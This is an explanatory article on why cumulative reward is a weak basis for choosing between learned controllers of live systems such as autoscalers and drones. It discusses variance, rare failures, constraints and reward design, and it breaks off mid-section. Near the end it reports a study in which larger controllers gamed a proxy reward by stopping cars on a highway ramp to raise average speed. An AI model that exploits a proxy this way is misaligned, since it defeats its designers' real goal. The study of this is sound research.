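# Evaluating learned controllers of live systems: the limits of cumulative reward and the use of composite trace-based scores

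## What is a learned controller, and what does cumulative reward measure?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that maps the observed state of a system to a control action. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning. The program receives a numerical reward after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Researchers have built such controllers for uses including computer networks, cloud management and congestion control. Many of these systems are live, meaning that they are in service and a bad action can slow pages for users, leave the operator paying for idle machines or cause an outage.

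Operators retrain a controller as conditions change, and they then have to decide whether the new version should replace the one in service. They usually compare the cumulative reward of the two versions, which is the sum of the rewards each earns over a set of test runs.

### The control loop

A web service can run as several identical copies, called replicas, spread over a cluster of machines. The service needs more replicas when load rises, and the extra ones waste money when load falls. A program called an autoscaler adds and removes replicas as load changes.

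Most autoscalers in production do not use reinforcement learning. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) notes that Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services on clusters, ships with scalers that compare one utilisation signal against a threshold. It describes such rules as robust and as needing few resources to run. The complaint against them is that they respond only after utilisation crosses the threshold, and that someone has to tune the threshold by hand for each application. *VERA* (2026), a paper on scaling memory for scientific workloads, adds a more basic argument for learning: each scaling action changes later states, so the problem is to choose a good sequence of actions, which reinforcement learning is designed to do.

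A learned autoscaler's **state** is the list of measurements it receives at each step. In *KIS-S* (2025), a simulator and autoscaler for services that run AI models on graphics processors, the state holds the number of active replicas, processor utilisation, request throughput and the 95th-percentile latency (the time within which 95% of requests are answered). The **action** is what the controller does next. In the simplest version, it removes one replica, does nothing or adds one, which Khilji and colleagues write as {−1, 0, +1}. The **reward** is a number the controller receives after each action. In *KIS-S*, it balances low latency against economical use of hardware.

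The **policy**, written π, is the rule that connects state to action. *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation* (Tesauro, Jong and colleagues, 2006) defined it for server management as a mapping from system states to management actions, and the definition has barely changed since. A policy can return a single action, π(s) = a, or a probability for each action, π(a | s), in which case the controller draws an action from those probabilities.

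In each turn of the *KIS-S* loop, the controller queries the monitoring system for the current state, the policy network selects an action, and a call to Kubernetes changes the number of replicas. The cluster then moves to a new state, partly because of the action and partly because of what users did in the meantime. The measurements also arrive late, by seconds to minutes for scaling tasks according to Khilji and colleagues, so the controller acts on a state that may already have passed.

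Some learned autoscalers have less control than this. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), which deals with small clusters at the edge of a network, the learned controller sets the utilisation target for Kubernetes' own autoscaler and a limit on incoming requests, but never the replica count itself. It also leaves Kubernetes' fail-safe mechanisms in place. A bad action therefore takes effect through a second, simpler controller, which may reduce the damage. Two papers on "an RL autoscaler" can thus describe programs with quite different power to cause an outage.

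A **trace** is the time-ordered record of one run. It contains the states and, where the system logs them, the actions and rewards. Operators learn nearly everything they know about a controller from traces.

### Return, with a worked sum

The theory behind all this models the system as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state, a reward r, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. The **return** of a trace τ with T steps is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk by how late it comes:

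$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

Setting γ = 1 gives the plain, undiscounted sum. Training aims at a policy whose expected return is as high as possible. Nobody can compute that expectation for a real cluster, so evaluators run the policy on N test traces and take the average:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G(\tau_i)$$

Suppose the reward charges 1 point per replica per step, plus 10 points for any step in which latency goes over its limit. (These prices are invented for the example.) Controller A starts with three replicas. Load jumps in the second step, latency breaks the limit, and A runs four replicas for the remaining two steps. Its rewards are −3, −13, −4 and −4, so its undiscounted return is −24. With γ = 0.9 the return is

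$$-3+0.9(-13)+0.81(-4)+0.729(-4)\approx-20.9$$

On another test trace, the load stays flat and A keeps its three replicas for four steps. The undiscounted return is −12. A's average return over the two traces is −18.

Controller B always keeps five replicas. It never breaks the latency limit and scores −20 on both traces, so A's average of −18 is better by 2 points. But B would win if more than two thirds of the test traces contained the jump in load. It would also win on the original two traces if the penalty for a breach were more than 14 points. The figure of −18 therefore depends on the mix of traces and the penalties as well as on A.

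Discounting also makes later penalties count for less. With γ = 0.9, a 10-point latency penalty counts for 9 points in the second step and 7.29 in the fourth, though an operator has no obvious reason to mind a late breach less than an early one. *Evaluating RL Algorithms*, a section of an online AI textbook, points out that the algorithms optimise discounted reward, while the usual plots of their performance show total reward. It recommends training and evaluating by whichever criterion suits the domain.

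The expectation also assumes that P stays roughly constant. Khilji and colleagues observe that standard methods assume a stationary or slowly drifting process, and that services running on shared clusters violate this assumption. An average return computed from last month's traces estimates how the policy would perform if last month's conditions recurred.

### Why return became the yardstick

The simplest reason to evaluate a controller by its return is that training maximises return. *VERA* describes Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as the preferred algorithm for autoscaling. PPO raises expected return in small steps. It computes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio to limit how much a single update can change the policy. After many thousands of these updates, evaluators naturally ask how much the return has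 increased. The reward function already exists, so they do not need to build another measure.

Return also comes as one number, and an operator has conflicting goals. A controller that cuts latency by 10% and raises the hardware bill by 8% is hard to place against its predecessor until somebody says what latency is worth. The reward function says so in advance, and the return settles the comparison. (Whether it settles it correctly depends on those prices, and the engineers who set them were often guessing.)

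Return also lets researchers compare algorithms that work in different ways. A method that estimates the value of each action and a method that adjusts action probabilities directly can both run on the same simulator, and their curves of cumulative reward can go on the same plot. In the textbook's terms, one algorithm dominates another if its curve lies consistently above the other's. This comparison works only while the reward function stays fixed. Karastoyanov (2026), in a conference abstract on choosing the size of virtual machines, criticizes most published work in that area for reporting only one random seed and one reward formulation, and instead reports fifteen training runs, with five seeds for each of three reward configurations. Returns from different reward configurations can't be compared directly, so an operator who changes the reward between two retrainings has to score both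 versions again under the same function to compare them.

### The decision to replace

A controller that kept experimenting while in service would sometimes try actions just to find out what they do, which is fine in a simulator but can be harmful on a customer's cluster. VMware, which sells software for running data centres, applied for a patent on a way to avoid this. *Methods and Systems That Safely Implement Control Policies Within Reinforcement-Learning-Based Management-System Agents* (Vilcu, Rudy and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that train in simulated and specialised training environments before running on live systems in "controller mode". In that mode the agent does not explore or try to improve its policy. It acts and produces traces, which are stored for a twin agent elsewhere to learn from. As extra protection, the live agent plans ahead before acting and works under budgets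 and constraints on its actions.

The documentation from MathWorks, whose software many control engineers use, equates the learning algorithm with the adaptation mechanism of an adaptive controller. VMware's design runs that mechanism alongside the live system rather than inside it.

Controllers were learning from other controllers' logs before deep learning reached the field. *Improvement of Systems Management Policies Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning*, a related paper on the hybrid method of Tesauro and colleagues, describes offline training on data from a system run by a policy based on queueing theory. It gives the same motive, to avoid poor performance during live learning. In VMware's cycle, however, the log comes from the previous learned version, so each version learns from data shaped by its predecessor's decisions.

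The patent application shows what VMware wanted to protect but is not evidence of how well the agents worked. It had not become a patent by April 2026, when Prosecution Insights (2026) listed a first, non-final rejection of 28 October 2025 as the latest event. The examiner held that the claims covered an abstract idea, but reported no earlier work that taught their combination of elements. The independent claims, as the examiner recites them, begin with training the twin on traces and end with updating the live controller with new policy information. They include no step that compares the old policy with the new one.

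*Property-Driven Evaluation of RL-Controllers in Self-Driving Datacenters* (Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) addresses that missing step. The paper comes from VMware's Aria Graph AI project, which periodically trains its controller on traces from customers' environments. After each round of training, someone has to choose between the new controller, the one in service and possibly candidates from earlier rounds. The paper describes reward statistics over the test set as the traditional basis for this choice. In one of its experiments, four controllers trained about a week apart on similar workloads had rewards between 131.5 and 132.1. The paper does not give the reward function, so a reader cannot tell whether a difference of 0.6 means a trivial loss or a serious failure. The operators presumably could, but a gap of less than half a percent is a weak reason to replace a controller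 that works.

A candidate that has never run live is also hard to score because the log records only what happened after the old controller's actions. If the old autoscaler never ran fewer than three replicas, its traces hold no direct evidence of what happens with two, so a candidate that tends to run two has to be scored another way, typically with a simulator. Chakravarthy and colleagues used synthetic data from a simulator for all their experiments. Khilji and colleagues warn that the effects of an action spread through queues, contention for hardware and the behaviour of other tenants, and that no simulator reproduces all of this.

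### Three questions that share one number

People use return to decide which training algorithm is better, which trained policy is better, and whether a policy is fit to deploy. They often use the same figure for all three decisions, although it is much better suited to some than to others.

A learning algorithm gives a different result each time it is run, so a fair comparison of algorithms needs many training runs of each. The textbook shows four runs of one simple learner on one small game. The runs differed in starting values, one learning setting and chance, and their reward curves were visibly different. A comparison may also count the reward lost during learning. The lowest point of the curve shows how much reward is lost before performance improves, and the point where the curve crosses zero shows when the algorithm has recovered that loss. Wu (2024), in an MIT lecture on evaluation,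 adds that a researcher with a new modification should test each existing method with and without it and analyse the paired differences, because comparing the modified method with unrelated ones does not isolate the modification's effect.

Very little of this matters to an operator choosing which of several trained networks to run. Once training is over, the choice doesn't depend on how costly it was or whether the same recipe usually produces something worse. Only the trace now varies, so it makes sense to run the candidates on the same test traces and look at the difference on each. Average return is a reasonable measure for this comparison, provided that the traces resemble the conditions the controller will face and the weights in the reward are about right.

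Fitness to deploy is harder to judge from return, because return has no natural pass mark. Controller A's −18 beats controller B's −20, but both might be unacceptable. One can borrow a pass mark by requiring the candidate to beat an existing controller, but the result then depends heavily on which one is chosen. Khilji and colleagues re-tested a well-known learned autoscaler over 30 windows of workload, with measurements arriving 10 seconds late. It beat the plain threshold rule bundled with its simulator by 965 cost units. On the same workload and cost measure, its advantage fell to 23 units against a rule equivalent to Kubernetes' current autoscaler, which ignores small deviations and waits before scaling down. When measurements arrived on time, the Kubernetes-style rule had a lower cost than the learned controller.

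It is also hard to judge a learned controller by reading its policy. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) describe this as a significant obstacle to adoption, because engineers cannot easily establish that a system is safe to deploy when its decisions are obscure. An engineer can read a threshold rule and see what it will do at 95% utilisation, but has to run a neural network, or prove something about it, to find out. Chakravarthy and colleagues use proof. They keep the reward and add scores for how steady a controller's actions are under small changes of input (robustness) and how consistently those actions move in the expected direction as load rises (monotonicity).

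## Why can controllers with similar reward behave differently on a live system?

Return adds up the rewards within a run, and evaluators then average it over many runs. Both steps lose information. The reward may also omit something that matters to the operator, and the test runs may never reach the states in which two controllers would act differently. Any of these problems can give two different controllers nearly the same score. Most of the evidence comes from simulated benchmarks and one small drone, so it is stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is in data centres.

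### Adding up over time

A run with rewards 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 and a run with rewards 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 both have a return of 40. If the 0 marks a step in which the service was down, only the second run had an outage, but the returns alone don't show this difference.

Discounting gives less weight to later losses, so it can even rank the run with the outage above the steady run. With γ = 0.9, the run with the outage scores 34.4 and the steady run scores 32.8. If the outage comes in the first step instead, that run scores 31.0 and ranks below the steady run.

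A plain sum is the right measure when losses add up. For example, five steps that each waste 2 units of machine hire cost the same as one step that wastes 10. Losses from outages don't add up this way, because a customer who tolerates slightly slow pages all day may leave after an hour with no pages at all.

The length of the test matters too. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, studied a standard exercise in which a controller applies torque to a pendulum to swing it upright and hold it there. The reward at each step is

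$$r=-\theta^2-0.1\,\omega^2-0.001\,a^2$$

where θ is the angle from upright, ω the speed of rotation and a the torque. A test lasts 200 steps, and the best controllers averaged about −150. A pendulum hanging straight down loses π², or about 9.9 points, per step. A return of −150 could therefore come from fifteen steps at the bottom followed by perfect balance, or from losing 0.75 points at every step and never settling.

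Some controllers can produce motions that never settle. Cyranka and colleagues proved that one published controller could send the pendulum into endless cycles in several versions of the simulator, losing at least 0.14 points per step. That minimum loss adds up to only 28 points in a 200-step test, but it would keep growing on a live system, which has no last step.

### Averaging over runs

*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) compares two imaginary robots with the same expected return. The first cooks an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. The second makes a slightly less excellent breakfast every day. Most people would want the second robot.

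What the second robot has is **policy reproducibility**, which means that one fixed policy gets similar returns when it runs many times under the same kind of noise. Flageat and colleagues measure the lack of it with the median absolute deviation (MAD). They run the policy N times, find the median return, and take the median distance of the returns from it:

$$\mathrm{MAD}(\pi)=\mathrm{median}_i\,\bigl|G(\tau_i)-\mathrm{median}_j\,G(\tau_j)\bigr|$$

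To compare policies, they subtract a multiple of this from the average return and call the result a lower confidence bound:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathrm{MAD}(\pi)$$

The user chooses α. Setting it to 0 gives back the ordinary average, and larger values penalise spread more heavily.

One experiment compared learning algorithms on two simulated walking robots, training each algorithm ten times and running each final policy 256 times. The algorithms included TD3, which is widely used for continuous control, and R-ES, which makes random changes to the network's parameters and moves towards those that give a high average return and a small spread over 32 repeats. On the four-legged robot, with noise in the motor commands, the average return was 5,003 for TD3 and 4,790 for R-ES. The MAD, a measure of spread, was 108 for TD3 and 0.55 for R-ES.

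TD3 beats R-ES by 4% on average return, but R-ES scores higher once α exceeds about 2. For this robot, the paper uses α = 2,000, which drops TD3's score to about −211,000 even though its MAD of 108 is only about 2% of its return. R-ES's advantage in reproducibility was much smaller on the other robot, where it had a MAD of 134 against TD3's 139 and a clearly lower average return. When the noise affected the network's parameters, R-ES on the four-legged robot had a MAD of 0.00 but an average return of 6, so it failed very consistently. Reproducibility is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how well the policy performs.

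A more serious problem is that MAD can be 0 even when some breakfasts are burnt. Say that every good breakfast scores 10 and every burnt one scores 0. Because 85% of the first robot's runs score 10, the median is 10 and the MAD is 0, so the robot looks perfectly reproducible. Flageat and colleagues chose MAD because it resists outliers, which can badly distort a standard deviation when there are few test runs. But an operator's outliers may be the outages. The standard deviation in this example is about 3.6, which would at least show that the scores vary. The paper repeats its comparison with standard deviations and finds similar trends, so little is lost by using them, though counting the failed runs would be better still.

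Random test runs are unlikely to find some rare failures, so Cyranka and colleagues searched for them deliberately. They define a **persistent solution** as a run that stays more than a set distance from the desired state throughout. Their program searches over starting positions for the run with the largest accumulated penalty. A second program then tries to prove that the bad run exists, using arithmetic that tracks every rounding error, because a simulated failure could be an artefact of the computer's limited precision.

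Several of the controllers were short formulas that approximate a trained neural network. Two of these formulas averaged −165 and −207 over 200 steps in the simulator used for training. For a formula of this kind, the search found a 1,000-step run with a return of −9,869.6, or −1,000 × π², which is the score of a pendulum that hangs straight down for the entire run. Every term in these formulas contains either the sine of the angle or the speed. Both are zero when the pendulum is at rest at the bottom, so the controller applies no torque. A random start almost never puts the pendulum in exactly that state, so the averages did not reveal this failure.

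The original neural network did better. Its worst run over 1,000 steps in the same simulator scored −426, which is poor compared with an average of −149 over 200 steps but far from a total failure.

### Costs that the reward leaves out

An autoscaler that runs 4, 4, 4 and 4 replicas over four steps uses as many replica-steps as one that runs 4, 5, 4 and 3. If both keep latency within its limit, a reward that penalizes only replica use and latency breaches gives them the same return. The reward doesn't account for the second autoscaler's three changes to the replica count, even though starting and stopping replicas takes work and can go wrong.

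The best measurements of such a drawback come from a four-rotor racing drone. Its controller receives the pilot's desired rates of rotation and sends a command to each motor many times a second. In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) flew the best controller from an earlier project, Neuroflight. It followed the desired rates well, but its motor commands oscillated rapidly, with a peak at about 330 Hz, and the motors overheated. The team had to cut the flights short to avoid destroying the hardware.

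They then trained new controllers with a redesigned reward and more realistic pilot commands, a method called RE+AL. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), a second paper from the same group, presents a different approach called CAPS. It keeps the reward simple and adds two penalties to the training objective, one when consecutive actions differ and one when similar states lead to different actions. The table gives the results in real flight, along with those of a PID controller, the conventional kind that corrects errors by a fixed formula. Roughness measures how much high-frequency movement the motor commands contain.

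| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness (× 10³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| RE+AL | 4.20 ± 1.14 | 5.86 ± 3.10 | – |
| CAPS | 9.28 ± 2.31 | 4.86 ± 2.32 | 0.16 ± 0.02 |

Neuroflight and the PID controller tracked almost equally well, but Neuroflight drew nearly three times the current. CAPS cut the current by almost 80% compared with Neuroflight, but its tracking error was also almost 80% higher. That error was judged acceptable for flight, though it might not be for racing. RE+AL cut the current by 74% and tracked slightly better than Neuroflight, so smoother control does not have to worsen tracking.

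Neuroflight's reward included a penalty for sudden changes in the motor commands. *How to Train your Quadrotor* reports that this reward consistently produced smooth control in simulation and that the oscillations appeared on the real drone, which would mean the problem came more from the simulator than from the reward. But the CAPS paper reports a roughness in simulation of 3.23 for Neuroflight and 0.29 for the PID controller, so measuring roughness there would have revealed a good part of the problem before anyone flew the drone.

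The CAPS paper's tests on a simulated lunar lander offer a cleaner comparison because no change of hardware affects the result. Controllers trained with TD3 averaged a reward of 271.1 without CAPS and 270.3 with it, so an operator who saw only the rewards would have had no reason to prefer either version. However, their roughness was 37.9 without CAPS and 16.7 with it. Each figure is an average over eleven trained controllers.

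Smoothness alone doesn't make a controller good, though, since one that never changes its action is perfectly smooth. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested CAPS on two tasks that require the controller to follow a moving target. CAPS scored −18.6 and −20.7, while the paper's own variant, which penalises zigzags more than steady change, scored −14.3 and −14.2. CAPS had smoothed away some of the movement the tasks required.

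*Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Nkhumise, 2026), a doctoral thesis on robotics, argues that cumulative reward does not always represent the behaviour designers want, and that evaluators therefore have to watch what the trained controller does. In the drone example, briefly flying it and touching the motors would have revealed what the tracking figures did not.

### States that the test runs never reached

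By definition, two controllers have the same return if they choose the same action in every state the test runs visit, even if they act differently in other states. More runs can distinguish them only if those runs reach new states, so a thousand traces from quiet weeks provide very little evidence of how an autoscaler behaves when load triples.

The way a simulator calculates motion can strongly affect how a controller behaves on a pendulum. The simulator advances the physics in small time steps, and more than one rule is accepted for calculating the next position. One rule updates the speed first and uses the new speed to update the position. Another calculates both from the old values. Cyranka and colleagues compared two controllers designed for the first rule, a published formula and a deep neural network, and then switched the simulator to the second rule.

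Under the first rule, the formula averaged −150 and the network averaged −149. Under the second rule, the formula fell to −703 and the network scored −138, although the pendulum, task and controllers were the same. An evaluator who had only the first pair of numbers would have judged the controllers about equal. Switching rules changes both how the simulated pendulum responds and where it goes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unvisited states. An operator who moves a controller from a simulator to a live system faces both changes at once.

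Even the deep network could lose control. In another exercise, where the controller moves a cart to balance a pole, the network averaged 761 over 100 runs with a smaller time step than in training. The standard deviation was only 18, so it looked very reliable. The search nevertheless found a 2,000-step run with an accumulated penalty of about 396,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the penalty includes the squared speeds of the cart and pole, and the search ignored the rule that ends a run when the cart leaves its track. But the run was clearly out of control, and the average and standard deviation gave no indication that this could happen.

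Engineers often prefer short formulas because they can read them, but in these experiments the formulas were less robust than the networks they came from. Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness increases with the number of parameters, though two toy problems and a handful of controllers are weak evidence for a general rule. The experiments do show that an easily read controller can still fail in states its author never considered.

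### When a gap in return is only noise

In the cases so far, controllers with similar returns behaved differently. Operators also see the opposite, where one controller scores slightly higher than another but the two are equally good.

Part of the variation comes from training. A **seed** is the number that starts a random number generator, and changing it changes the network's starting parameters and the actions the network tries while learning. An operator with a few finished controllers needs to consider only the variation between test traces.

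A **confidence interval** expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the returns of N independent runs have standard deviation s, the usual 95% interval for the average is

$$\hat J(\pi)\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt N}$$

The standard error of an average is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation and N is the number of runs. For the two pendulum controllers, the standard deviations were 87 and 86 over 100 runs, so each average has a standard error of nearly 9 points. If the runs are independent, the interval for the difference between the controllers is about ±24, so the 1-point difference could easily be chance. Under the second simulator rule, the difference was 565 points, far too large to be chance given an interval of about ±89. Running both controllers on the same traces usually narrows the interval, because a hard trace lowers both scores.

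Equally good controllers can still get different average scores by chance. With four of them, the best average typically exceeds the worst by about two standard errors, so a standard error of 0.3 would be enough to produce the 0.6-point spread among the four VMware controllers. If those four were equally good, the winner would have ranked first by luck, and its score would probably drop on a new set of traces.

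Researchers who compare algorithms often have only a few training runs of each, so one unusual run can dominate the average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed using the **interquartile mean**, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. To get an interval, they resample the runs at random many times, recalculate this mean each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Flageat and colleagues use both techniques to summarise their ten training runs.

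The interquartile mean is sensible for judging a training method, but dangerous if an operator applies it to the test runs of one controller. The burnt eggs make up 15% of the breakfasts and all fall within the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean discards, so the score would be a perfect 10. An operator should report the average with its interval and look at the worst runs separately.

### Which version of the controller gets the score

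Training produces a long series of policies, some of which are saved as checkpoints. Performance can fall from one checkpoint to the next, so a reported return depends on the rule used to choose the checkpoint as well as on the training. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) tested three rules that common software libraries use.

The simplest rule is to keep the last policy. Another is to keep the policy with the best average over recent training episodes, which adds no overhead, although those episodes may come from several successive policies. A third is to pause training at intervals and run the current policy on separate validation episodes. In this study, each check used five episodes, and the checks together added about 20% overhead to training.

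Echevarrieta and colleagues trained controllers with PPO on seven simulated tasks, using 30 seeds for each. They measured the quality of every policy in a training run by running it from 500 fixed starting states that the validation rule did not use. They scored the policy each rule chose on a scale from 0, for the worst policy seen in that training run, to 1, for the best. They divided training into early, middle and late phases, giving 63 cases across three rules and seven tasks. The median score was above 0.75 in 61 of them.

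So the rule often makes only a moderate difference. But the scale can make a large loss look small, because the worst policy, which scores 0, has usually barely started to learn. If the worst return was −100 and the best was 300, a policy with a return of 200 scores 0.75, even though its return is a third below the best.

The differences were larger where training was unstable. When the last policy was still close to the best so far, validation chose a better policy than the last-policy rule in 66% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. When performance had fallen far below its peak, validation chose the better policy every time. The rule based on training episodes did only slightly better than taking the last policy. Echevarrieta and colleagues link this to PPO's use of the same episodes to update the policy, which can make the estimates too optimistic. These results come from one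 algorithm on standard benchmarks, and they expect other algorithms to produce different patterns of decline.

An operator who keeps candidates from several rounds of retraining faces the same choice on a larger scale. The operator can validate the candidates on separate traces, but the winner then needs a fresh set of traces for its final score, because the operator used the validation score to select it. This process still finds the best policy only for the simulator that ran the tests. When Mysore and colleagues trained their drone controllers for longer than usual, the controllers improved in simulation but often flew worse on the real drone.

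## Could a better reward function remove the need for other measures?

If the reward function leaves something out, the obvious remedy is to add it. The function can penalize an autoscaler for each replica restart, or a drone for rough commands that overheat its motors. If it penalized every unwanted behavior, return would again be the only number an operator needs. On this view, separate scores for robustness and monotonicity are needed only because the reward function is incomplete.

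There is even a simple proof that a suitable reward always exists, in one sense. Take any policy that chooses a definite action in each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for each action that matches this policy, and −1 for each that doesn't, makes it the best policy. (An operator who could write down that reward would already have the controller, so the proof is less useful than it sounds.)

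### When a reward can express a preference

The general claim is the **reward hypothesis**, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that we can treat all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They start from an operator's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The preferences have to meet five conditions:

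- Completeness: the operator can compare any two gambles, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: an operator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the operator mixes each of them with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor γ(t), whatever the histories contain.

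If and only if all five hold, there is a reward r for single steps and a discount γ between 0 and 1, which may vary from step to step, such that the value u of a history h with step t in front of it is

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

If only the first four conditions hold, the change in value at each step can still serve as a reward. But that reward may depend on everything that happened earlier in the run, and the usual training algorithms assume that it depends only on the latest step.

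### Requirements that depend on the past

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no reward on single steps can express certain tasks. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. In practice, a storage controller might place the main copy of a file and then the backup, each at site 1 or site 2, for an operator who wants the copies at different sites. This is the same task if the state shows which copy comes next but not where the first one went.

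Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for putting the main copy at site 1 or site 2, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards for the backup. The two acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁. The two unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are.

Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real operators don't pick their requirements at random, so the exact shares mean little for them. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments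 but no single reward that works in both. This result is more worrying in practice, because an engineer who writes a reward for the simulator and reuses it on the live system is assuming that one reward works in both.

A limit such as "at most two restarts in any hour" has the same difficulty. With a fixed penalty per restart and no discounting, three restarts in ten minutes receive the same total penalty as three spread over a day. The limit violates the fifth condition. An hour with one restart and an hour with two are both within the limit, so suppose the operator values them equally. If one more restart is added at the beginning of each, the first run is still acceptable but the second is not, so the operator no longer values them equally. The condition requires the new difference in value to be γ times the original difference, which was zero.

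Adding memory to the state solves this problem. If the state includes the times of the last two restarts, a new restart breaks the limit exactly when the earlier of the two was less than an hour ago, and the reward function can penalize it immediately. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, automate this approach. They translate a written requirement into a monitor, a small program that reads the states as they arrive, keeps the record needed to check the requirement, and outputs a reward. They prove that once this record is part of the state, a policy that looks only at the current state can do as well as any other. For a safety requirement, the monitor can also give a fixed penalty from the first violation to the end of the run, so that the controller can't offset the violation with later rewards.

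The storage and restart examples are weak arguments against return. An engineer who knows about the restart limit can write it into the reward, although this enlarges the state and probably slows training. For an evaluator, counting the restarts in the finished trace is easier and doesn't require changing the controller.

### Limits that are not for sale

A reward puts a price on every failure, and at some price the failure becomes worth having. Operators often don't think of outages this way. **Constrained reinforcement learning** keeps the limit separate from the reward. It maximises expected return subject to a ceiling d on the expected total of some cost c:

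$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t c_t\Bigr]\le d$$

A common way to train such a controller is to put a penalty weight on the quantity being limited and adjust it during training, raising it while the controller exceeds the limit and lowering it when the controller is below the limit. A limit and an ordinary penalty can still lead an operator to choose different finished controllers, even though this method resembles an ordinary penalty whose weight doesn't have to be guessed. A hypothetical example has three candidates and a limit of two latency breaches a day.

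| Candidate | Breaches per day | Machine cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 10 |
| Q | 2 | 15 |
| R | 0 | 16 |

Q has the lowest cost of the candidates within the limit, but no penalty per breach gives it the lowest total cost. Q beats P only if the penalty is above 1.25, and beats R only if it is below 0.5. An operator who ranks the candidates by a single return will therefore pick P or R, whatever the penalty.

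Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity. The same three candidates illustrate the violation of independence. The operator prefers Q to P because P breaks the limit. Now suppose R runs on two days in three, chosen at random, and the operator must choose Q or P for the remaining days. Using P gives an average of exactly two breaches a day and a cost of 14, while using Q gives a cost of about 15.7. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the operator now prefers P.

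The example exposes a fault in the constraint rather than irrationality in the operator. A ceiling on an average lets quiet days offset bad ones, and P still causes six breaches whenever it runs. An operator who means "never more than two" has to apply the limit to each day separately. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that anyone who accepts the hypothesis gives up goals that they cannot compare or put on a common scale. Keeping several rewards separate is more flexible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that separate rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, which a single reward sometimes cannot.

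A large enough penalty for failure acts like a hard limit in expectation, but a finite test can miss rare failures entirely. Suppose a failure carries a penalty of 10,000 points and happens in one run out of 1,000. It lowers the true average return by 10 points, yet about 90% of 100-run tests will contain no failures. Reporting failures separately doesn't detect more of them, but it keeps the few that do occur from being lost in the average.

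### What happens when the reward is slightly wrong

All of this assumes that the engineers know what they want and weight it correctly in the reward. Usually they write a **proxy**, a reward that is easier to measure than the real goal and tends to rise and fall with it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID restrictions, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment they fixed a "true" reward and then wrote plausible proxies for it, nine in total. They trained controllers with networks of very different sizes on the proxies and scored them on the true reward.

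In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. The clearest case involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward penalised commute time, while the proxy rewarded average speed. Small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. This raised average speed, but it also raised average commute time because the cars on the ramp stayed there.

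Four of the proxies had the right terms but the wrong weights, and only one of those four did damage in this comparison. The other five used the wrong quantity, left one out or measured it over too small an area, and four of them did damage. This partly supports the case for fixing the reward by adding the missing term. But one of the proxies that seemed harmless, which gave too little weight to smooth movement in the Atari game, also lost true reward when the controller trained for longer.

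Checking that the proxy tracks the goal gives little protection. Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations between proxy and true reward in most cases, including some where training did damage. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains that a designer checks the proxy against ordinary behaviour, but training then moves the controller into states that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches. Human drivers don't stop indefinitely on a ramp, so their data can't show that average speed is a bad guide there. The paper compared an ordinary starting policy with one trained on the proxy and one trained on the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

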